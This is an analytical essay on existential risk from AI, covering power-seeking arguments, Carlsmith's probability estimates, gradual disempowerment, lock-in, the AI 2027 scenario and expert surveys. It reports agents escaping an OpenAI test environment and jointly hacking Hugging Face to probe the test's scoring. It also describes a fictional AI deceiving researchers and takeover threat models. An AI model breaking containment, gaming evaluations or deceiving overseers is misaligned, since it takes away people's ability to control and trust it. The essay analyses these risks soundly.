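This answers the objection that the argument uses one word in two senses. A person can know what morality requires without caring about it, as a skilled confidence trickster does. But Häggström leaves open the possibility that there are moral facts independent of anyone's goals, which a superintelligence might discover and act on.

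A bigger gap is that his machine has a single, fixed final goal. Most people don't have one, and they work out what they want partly by reflecting on it. If trained AI is like us in this respect, reflection could change its goals, for better or worse. Müller and Cannon still think that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that existential risk is worth investigating in case their argument is wrong.

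### Must a trained system be single-minded?

The AI models of 2026 don't behave much like paperclip maximisers. Thorstad tested an older one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad argues that a badly worded goal is most dangerous when a machine can't understand what people mean by it. He adds that the known cases of goals going wrong in new settings mostly involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the failure a catastrophe would require.

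An AI with several goals could be dangerous if concern for people carried too little weight. Suppose an agent counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 100 points. If each doubling of its resources is worth one point, a billionfold increase, about thirty doublings, is worth only 30 points, so the agent leaves us alone. If instead each extra unit of resources is worth one point, gaining 101 units is enough to outweigh the loss. Thorstad calls the second pattern "rapid swamping". He sees no good argument that developers will build and deploy agents like that.

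The best reply is that GPT-4o's answer shows only that it can give the answer people want to hear. Training rewards good answers to questions about tumours, but a model that gives them may still behave badly when it has a real opportunity. A system that isn't usually single-minded could also do great harm by putting a task ahead of everything else at a critical moment. This is a reasonable worry about reliability, but it is a weaker claim than that AI will seek world domination by default. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) takes a similar view, that the philosophical criticisms change what researchers have to show without removing the concern. It tests for power-seeking by having a judge model score written responses to six kinds of task, so it too measures what models write rather than what they do.

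Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is the default. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known theorem in 2021, which is roughly that states with more options are better for an agent under most ways of assigning rewards. Suppose an agent can shut down for good or go to any of three other states and stay there. If we shuffle the rewards among the four states, the highest lands on shutdown a quarter of the time, so a patient agent would avoid shutdown in three cases out of four. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly defines a convergent goal as one that an agent with randomly generated final goals would probably pursue. The randomness represents our ignorance of those final goals.

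Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of a hundred harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. The highest reward is then in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 103, so by the same reasoning nearly every agent would choose to be harmless. If that is absurd because the sheep-counting states are all alike, then counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. The theorem shows that options are useful to an agent whose goals we know nothing about. We know something about the goals of a system that people have trained, and the main question is how much.

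### Kaplan's case that the risk is invented

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, rejects the whole argument. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, he called existential risk from AI "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction, and compared it to the chance of aliens landing tomorrow. He accepts that AI can do a lot of damage and needs proper controls.

In an essay for Persuasion, Kaplan attributes three beliefs to the "doomers": that intelligence is objectively measurable, that machines will soon improve themselves without limit, and that they will spontaneously grow their own goals. The case for danger doesn't need any of these. A machine can be better than us at every relevant task even if no single scale of intelligence exists. It needn't improve without limit either, since Carlsmith's argument requires only that it outdo the best people at some tasks that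 bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. And nobody has to suppose that goals appear from nowhere. The agent that hoarded keys got its goal from training that people had set up. (Steven Pinker's related objections, about dominance and paperclips, come up in his exchange with Scott Alexander.)

Kaplan also suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible the claim becomes. An AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine. This is a good reason to want AI, but one outcome doesn't rule out the other. A technology could have a 90% chance of curing terrible diseases and a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. The cures reduce the overall danger only if they prevent some other catastrophe, and the size of the reduction depends on how large that danger was.

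An idea from science fiction can still come true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. But films make a machine uprising easy to picture, which can make it seem more likely than it is, and that is a reason to check the premises. Kaplan's strongest evidence on those premises concerns a real incident.

### When agents exceeded their instructions

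In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was the best known of several incidents that year in which agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked.

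Kaplan told Mounk that the public had badly misunderstood the incident. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the models' usual safety controls, which is a sensible way to test what they can do. The thousand agents were one program running many times over. He called the escape "a total failure of the test environment" and blames the people who designed that environment.

He is right that people were responsible, and that behaviour with the controls off is a poor guide to how released products behave, but neither point is very reassuring. The argument for danger doesn't require malice or many independent minds. Copies of one program share the same faults, which makes it easier for hundreds of them to go wrong together. And if AI companies build faulty test environments, good containment matters more.

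The incident shows that agents working on an assigned task may take serious steps that nobody authorised, and may cooperate to do so. It also shows that detection can be slow. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI says it did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

That supports the second of Thorstad's three claims, that agents will sometimes pursue power, if access to other people's computers counts as power. It is very weak evidence for the third. The agents had the narrow aim of understanding a scoring system, and METR's findings don't suggest that they were seeking lasting control over anybody. The incident also doesn't show that a more capable system would fail in the same way, because developers can respond to what they learn. It would be more worrying if similar breakouts continued after several rounds of better training and containment, or if agents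 had begun preparing for them long before any task called for it.

### Putting numbers on the argument

Carlsmith's report divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each credence in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith wrote the report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

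| Premise | Credence | His reasons |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Planning helps with many tasks, though collections of specialised tools might be enough |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Controlling goals is hard, but tests and training might remove most power-seeking |
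| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some companies will be reckless, though earlier warnings should help |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, but things would already look dire |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Very likely, though he hadn't thought about it much |

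Multiplying the credences gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so it doesn't show which premises he had changed his mind about.

He calls the original figure highly unstable. It varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and when he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. An existential catastrophe here means one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. The AI systems needn't be superintelligent. If someone is certain that such systems will exist by 2070, the first premise becomes 100% and the total rises to about 8%.

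The dispute between people like Thorstad and people like Yudkowsky depends most on how hard it is to avoid power-seeking systems and whether people would lose control completely. This table varies the figures for those two premises and keeps Carlsmith's figures for the other four.

| | Complete loss of control: 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding power-seeking is much harder: 20%** | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
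| **40%** | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10% |
| **80%** | 5.1% | 10% | 21% |

Doubling two of the inputs instead of halving them makes the answer sixteen times larger, so two people can agree on most of the argument and still disagree about whether the danger is remote or alarming. The table also shows where further evidence would help most. More evidence that capable AI is coming can't raise Carlsmith's 5% above 8%, but good evidence about whether training removes power-seeking could move it much further in either direction.

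### Errors in multiplying

People often estimate the probability of each step separately and then multiply the probabilities as though the steps were independent. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, there is a 90% chance of a trillion-dollar failure and a 70% chance that such a failure grows into a complete loss of control. If it is easy, the chances are 10% and 5%.

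In this example, AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard to control, there is a 90% chance of a trillion-dollar failure and then a 70% chance of the next step. If it is easy to control, those chances are 10% and 5%. The chance that both steps happen is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 32%. Averaging each step over the two possibilities before multiplying gives 50% × 37.5%, or about 19%. This is too low because a trillion-dollar failure would make it 90% likely that AI was hard to control, which would raise the chance of the next step from 37.5% to 63.5%.

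Carlsmith avoids this mistake in principle by making every credence conditional on the earlier premises. But he warns that it is hard to imagine really learning that those premises are true, so even conditional estimates may be too low.

The number of steps can also distort the final probability. People hesitate to say 99%, so they give 80% to a step they are fairly sure of. Three such steps multiply to 51%, ten to 11% and twenty to about 1%. Anyone can therefore make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. To check his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, as he more or less admits, because he had already seen the first answer.

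Splitting an outcome into many required steps can also make safety look unlikely. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's framing biases risk estimates downwards because it asks how people might avoid catastrophe, not how they might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of success is only 33%. Soares has made a related objection, that many different failures could each lead to disaster. Neither way of dividing the problem is automatically correct, so it is worth doing both. If the resulting chances of disaster and safety don't add up to 100%, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

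Finally, the product covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith says a catastrophe from power-seeking AI could happen even if some of his premises were false. Someone might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like that. His figure also leaves out people who use AI to seize power for themselves. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a sudden, decisive catastrophe from one that accumulates as AI weakens the institutions that hold society together. Leaving these other routes out of an estimate of the total risk treats their probability as zero. Suppose, purely for illustration, that misuse has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and gradual decline has a 2% chance. If power-seeking has a 5% chance and the three are independent, the total is 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98), or nearly 10%.

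### Working backwards from extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy institute, started from human extinction and asked what an AI would have to do to cause it, rather than multiplying probabilities. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate.

Human extinction would be very hard to cause, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over most of the planet. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 survivors. The RAND team couldn't show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction in any of the three ways, but couldn't rule it out either. An AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after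 people were gone.

This list is useful because governments and companies can watch for the separate abilities, whatever they think of Carlsmith's percentages. It also shows a gap in many predictions of doom, which go straight from "the machine would be much cleverer than us" to "everyone would die". But the method depends on what the analysts can think of, and a superintelligence might find a way that they couldn't. That argument shouldn't count for much without some idea of how the machine would do it, because it could make almost anything seem possible.

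Requiring the AI to aim at extinction may also be too strict. People have wiped out many species unintentionally by taking over their habitats. If an AI did the same to us, it would probably take a long time, and people would try to stop it, but they might already have lost the power to do so. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires only that people lose power. If 800,000 people survived with no prospect of ever recovering or controlling their own future, that would still be an existential catastrophe. The RAND findings are therefore a good reason to lower an estimate of the probability of extinction, but a much weaker reason to lower Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

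## Describing long-run outcomes

If people avoid or survive a catastrophe, what happens to them afterwards is still an open question. Trends measured over a few years are a poor guide to the year 2126, because a war or an invention early in the century would change nearly everything that came later. But it is still possible to list the main possible outcomes and ask what would have to be true for each to last.

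### A set of outcomes

Bostrom's essay *The Future of Humanity* sorts long-run futures into extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau near the present level, and a "posthuman" condition far beyond it. Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes twelve futures, which differ mostly in who is in charge. In one, an AI keeps people much as a zoo keeps animals, and in another, a surveillance state stops anyone from building superintelligence.

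Asking a few questions in order produces a list that covers the same outcomes. Does AI go far beyond human level? If it does, do people survive? If they survive, do they still decide what happens, and how many of them take part?

| Outcome | What happens | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| AI levels off | Progress stalls for decades | A new method or much cheaper chips |
| AI spreads gradually under human control | Work changes over decades, and people still make the main decisions | Competition that rewards handing decisions to AI |
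| Humans lose influence by degrees | AI takes over the work, then the decisions | People reclaiming control while they can |
| A few people or states hold power | AI replaces the soldiers, officials and workers that rulers used to need | Rivals, revolts, quarrels over succession |
| Extinction | Nobody is left | Nothing |
| Lasting flourishing | People live well and can correct their mistakes | Any of the disasters above |
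| Something else | For example, a sudden AI takeover that people survive, or a war that sets technology back by centuries | It depends on the case |

Anyone who assigns probabilities to these rows has to name a date, because AI could level off until 2060 and then cause extinction in 2080. If someone gives extinction a 20% chance by 2100, the remaining 80% is split between flourishing and the other five rows, though people often mistakenly assign it all to flourishing.

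Several of these outcomes could threaten at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power and value lock-in as separate "grand challenges". MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could pack a century of technological progress into a few years. At ten times the historical speed, governments would have had less than four months, instead of three years, between the start of the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima to decide what to do about the bomb. According to a summary of the paper, a century's progress in a decade doesn't require recursive self-improvement, only AI that can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. Slow experiments and slow adoption are reasons to doubt that pace. But the list of challenges is useful at any speed, since a company could have perfect control of its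 AI and still use it to stage a coup.

### Losing influence by degrees

People could lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they depend on people. People exert control visibly through voting and boycotts, and less visibly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced. Nobody has seen a modern society without this dependence, so its importance is easy to overlook.

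In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose that income and with it much of their say over what the economy produces. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the process.

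The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas that ruined the communities that held them have tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea even if it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

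Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the human share of spending falls from 70% to 10%. People would be disempowered in relative terms, since they would spend about 43% more than before but direct only a tenth of the economy. If their share fell to 1%, they would be disempowered in absolute terms, since they would spend about 86% less than before and might struggle to outbid AI companies for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could become absolute after decades of apparent prosperity.

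Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against a later collapse. A fall in labour's share of income, or in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, would be a better warning sign.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. The objection is fair because mass unemployment might bring strikes, bans or a collapse in demand, any of which could slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection by arguing that the pressures on the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another, but they show only that this could happen, without showing how strong the effect would be.

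People can also have influence without working. Pensioners vote and own property, though they do so in societies that still need workers. States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and remains one. If these cases are a guide, much depends on the rules a country adopts before its people's labour loses its value. Ownership matters too, because if people continue to own the AI companies, they will receive the profits, and the result might be rule by a few shareholders instead of by machines.

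### What would make an outcome last

*What is lock-in?* compares several definitions of the term. Under a broad definition, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's narrower definition requires a single, AI-based decision-making power with unchanging values at the top of the world order. Extinction is locked in under the broad definition but not under Riedel's.

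If a regime has the same chance *h* of ending each year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

| Yearly chance of ending | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A regime that looks very stable to the people living under it can have almost no chance of lasting a millennium. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of ending would have to be about one in 1.4 million. A claim that a regime will last that long should therefore include a reason to expect this risk to fall towards zero and stay there.

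*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that a regime with advanced AI and no serious rivals could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Past regimes ended because rulers died, heirs wanted different things, armies changed sides or rivals grew stronger. AI could remove these causes. A regime could store its founders' values digitally, perhaps in the form of an AI that understood them, and keep copies in different places to detect and correct errors. If each of five copies had an independent 1% chance of corruption every year, the chance of a majority being corrupted in the same year would be about one in 100,000. When a new situation made the founders' wishes unclear, the regime could start up an unaltered copy and ask it. AI officials and soldiers built to share the regime's aims would have no reason to rebel.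 The paper claims that such a regime would be technologically feasible, not that anyone would create one.

All of this assumes that developers can make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, which they can't yet do. The five copies would also share any flaw in the original. A copy made in 2050 might have no sensible answer to a question that arises in 3050, and a regime that followed its advice anyway could make a fatal mistake. Large programs and old organisations tend to become harder to repair as fixes accumulate. A world with several great powers might never produce a single regime, although the powers could build AI systems to enforce a treaty among themselves.

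Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history, calls his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. The lock-in argument still makes it unsafe to assume that future regimes will be as fragile as past ones, but it gives no measured value for *h*.

Uncertainty about *h* can make a large difference to long-run estimates. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a future regime would have a 1% yearly risk of ending, and a 10% chance that AI would cut that risk to 0.001%. The regime then has about a 10% chance of lasting a millennium, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Averaging the two yearly risks before doing the calculation gives about 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of almost a thousand.

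Stability is not good in itself. If a European government had locked in its values in 1700, it would have locked in slavery. A flourishing society would have to be very unlikely to collapse but still able to revise its values, which is harder to achieve than permanence.

### AI 2027

Some forecasters describe one future in detail instead of listing outcomes. The best-known attempt is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. They wrote the scenario a few months at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from over 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

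In TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research. During 2027 its models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. At the turning point, researchers discover that the AI has been lying to them and making its successors loyal to itself, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. The company can slow down or keep racing. The scenario has an ending for each choice, and in one of them the AI kills everyone.

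AI 2027 based its scenario up to the end of 2026 mainly on straight-line extrapolation. It treated the rest as much less certain, and said the final stretch could plausibly go about five times faster or slower. Its most likely single year for AGI was 2027, but its authors' median dates were later. The two are compatible because, if 2027 has a 15% chance and no other year has more than 10%, 2027 is the most likely year even if AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2030.

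*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story, and that most of the unmeasured predictions were on schedule. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) graded the story again and put progress at 70–90% of the story's pace. The table gives some of the predictions from the two reviews.

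| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion annualised revenue for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | Reached by October |
| The leading company 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0–2 months ahead |
| China merges its AI projects from mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

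The story reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 51 months, until mid-2029. The authors added up to a year to that date because they expect spending on chips and staff to grow more slowly.

Few forecasters publish predictions this specific and then grade them in public, so the grading deserves some credit. But the authors were grading their own work. The February figure would have been 75% or 84% if they had averaged individual predictions instead of categories, and for August they removed the old benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. Part of the apparent speedup may come from that change. More importantly, the grades so far cover the period of steady progress, so they are weak evidence about the runaway progress of 2027 or about either ending. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*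 added that nobody can grade claims about whether models are aligned the way they can grade a benchmark score.

The most detailed criticism of the mathematics is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. It examines a curve to which the AI 2027 forecasters gave about 40% of their probability. The curve starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of four and a half months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, wherever the horizon starts. With a starting point of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the simulation still gave 2035 as the median date for superhuman coders. The model therefore makes little use of the evidence about what present AI can do. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* replies that titotal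 sometimes demands too close a fit to past data, and the forecasters did intend the curve only for a limited range.

They have since moved away from it. Lifland and his co-authors now concede that it is unclear which time horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers, and they prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on three estimates, each open to dispute: AI doubles programmers' speed at present, the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and a twentyfold speed-up would amount to full automation. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

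Other critics think the scenario is too optimistic. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises its emphasis on recursive self-improvement but considers only the racing ending realistic, and says the other ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

### Why detail persuades

Every detail a forecaster adds to a story can only lower its probability, because the chance of A and B together can't exceed the chance of A alone. If a scenario has twenty details and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance that all of them come true is 12%. Yet details make a story easier to imagine and so easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet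 Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although its event was a special case of the first group's.

In *AI 2027*, China merges its AI research and moves most of its new chips to a zone around the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Naming Tianwan makes the passage more vivid but makes the prediction less likely to be true than "China makes AI a higher priority". The whole story won't come true, and its authors never expected it to, so it makes more sense to set the details aside and judge the few claims that the ending depends on, such as whether AI can automate research, whether developers would notice deception, and whether they would stop if they noticed it.

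Scenario writers can also reduce the influence of a single story by writing several. The Centre for Future Generations used elements of morphological analysis, in which planners list the main uncertainties and combine their possible values. Three uncertainties with two values each produce eight combinations, including some that writers might not otherwise have considered.

### Whether anyone can know the far future

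Some philosophers think that even a careful set of outcomes can't guide action. Asking a stranger for directions delays him by a minute, which may change which child he later conceives, and therefore who is alive in a thousand years. In 2000, James Lenman used cases like this to argue that we are clueless about nearly all the consequences of what we do. Hilary Greaves answered in 2016 that this kind of cluelessness is mostly harmless, because we have no more reason to expect a disaster from asking than from not asking, so the unknown effects cancel out and we can ignore them.

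She thought another kind was more troubling. Slowing AI down would give researchers more time to make it safe, but it might also hand the lead to less careful developers. There is no obvious way to weigh these reasons against each other, so assuming that they cancel out would be arbitrary.

People who want to influence the far future argue that they don't have to predict its details. If humanity dies out in 2100, nobody will be alive in 3100. Lasting outcomes are in this respect easier to forecast than the politics of 2060. This argument best supports the claim that extinction would last. It doesn't show which policies would prevent extinction, or that preventing it would be good, which also depends on whether future people's lives would be worth living. Many therefore prefer measures that keep options open, such as being able to pause development, over measures that bet on one forecast.

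Another objection is that effects fade. David Thorstad has argued that this is true of most of what we do. If a good policy has a 1% chance each year of being undone, its effect lasts only a hundred years on average. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has shown how much depends on uncertainty about that rate. If a forecaster has 90% credence in a rate of 1% and 10% credence in a rate of 0.001%, the average rises to about 10,000 years, and over 99% of that comes from the rate they think far less likely. Supporters conclude that even a modest chance of lock-in should dominate the decision, while sceptics object that the result rests almost entirely on a credence that is little more than a guess.

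The sceptics are right to distrust such a number, but the case for caution about AI does not depend on it. Eight billion people are alive now, so reducing the chance that AI kills them all by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives on average, even if every effect on later generations faded to nothing.

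## Weighing expert opinion and arguments about motives

Most people can't check a model of self-improvement or an estimate of extinction risk, so they ask what experts think, and they can find an expert to support almost any answer. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg said 60–80%. Others called the risk low, and some wouldn't give a number because they thought people knew far too little.

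### What the main surveys asked

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the best-known surveys of expert opinion, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The results are older than any of today's language models, though a copy of the paper posted online in 2025 can make them look recent. Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

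AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the third round, from October 2023. The group ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

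| | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI Impacts, 2023 | AI Impacts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 170 of 549 people (31%) | 2,778 people (15% of those contacted) | 2,052 people (10%), of whom 1,580 counted |
| What the AI can do | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | The same |
| Even chance by (median) | 2040 | 2047 | 2042 |
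| Chance of catastrophe | 18% on average, for an existential catastrophe | Median 5%, for extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | Median 10%, average 18.3%, for the same |

The people who said 2042 were expecting faster progress than those who said 2040, because they were forecasting a much greater achievement only two years later. Their date was for a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people, while the 2040 date was for one that does most jobs as well as a typical person.

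The 2012–13 results also depend heavily on who was in the sample. People from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted gave 115 of the 170 answers. The whole sample gave a median probability of 75% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median was 90% among people from the AGI conferences and 50% among the most-cited authors. The average probability of existential catastrophe was 24% in the AGI group and 8% among the most-cited authors.

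The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a different approach, a panel that answers new questions over three years. It includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. In June 2026 the institute reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. For the experts, an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and an even chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does give roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

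### How wording changes the answer

In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when machines can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labour", the point when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

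Nobody has explained this 69-year gap. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi considers whether respondents expected people to reserve at least one job for humans, but the definition covers only what machines *could* do. Perhaps "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a judge and the difficulties of replacing one, while "every task" is too abstract to bring specific difficulties to mind. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round.

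Quoting 2047 without 2116 gives only half of the result. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. It summarises the 2023 answers to both questions as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Estimates of danger also change when people repeat them. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, so someone who gave extinction a 2% chance and disempowerment 8% would have answered 10%. In an earlier tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone, and the estimated chance from AI this century was near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could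 Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

IDM also reports that a panel of 272 experts, convened by researchers at MIT, judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel counted any loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, a threshold Carlsmith puts below the damage from Hurricane Katrina. This helps explain why the panel's figures sound far more alarming than 3% over a century.

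Individual estimates need the same care. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three from people who have worked at leading laboratories. Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade, and Geoffrey Irving put it at about 50%, with no date given. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought such measures had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

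Asking people for their main worry gives a different result again. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. Estimates of danger also don't translate directly into policy preferences. In the 2024 round, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster than it was, and another 34% preferred a slower pace.

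Even specialists in forecasting can misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of panellists would later judge each scenario to have come closest to reality, but at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who was certain that progress would be slow might still have predicted that only 70% of the panel would call it slow. The institute corrected its report after the blogger titotal and others pointed out the problem.

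### Who answers

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. If researchers who hold that view were twice as likely to reply as those who don't, their true share would be *p* in

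2*p* ÷ (2*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.51,

which gives 34%. If they were three times as likely to reply, it would be 26%. A strong bias would turn half of the field into a quarter of it, but it would not make the concern rare.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the bias is probably small. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. The stronger evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. Campaigners rushing to fill in the survey can't have produced that group's estimate.

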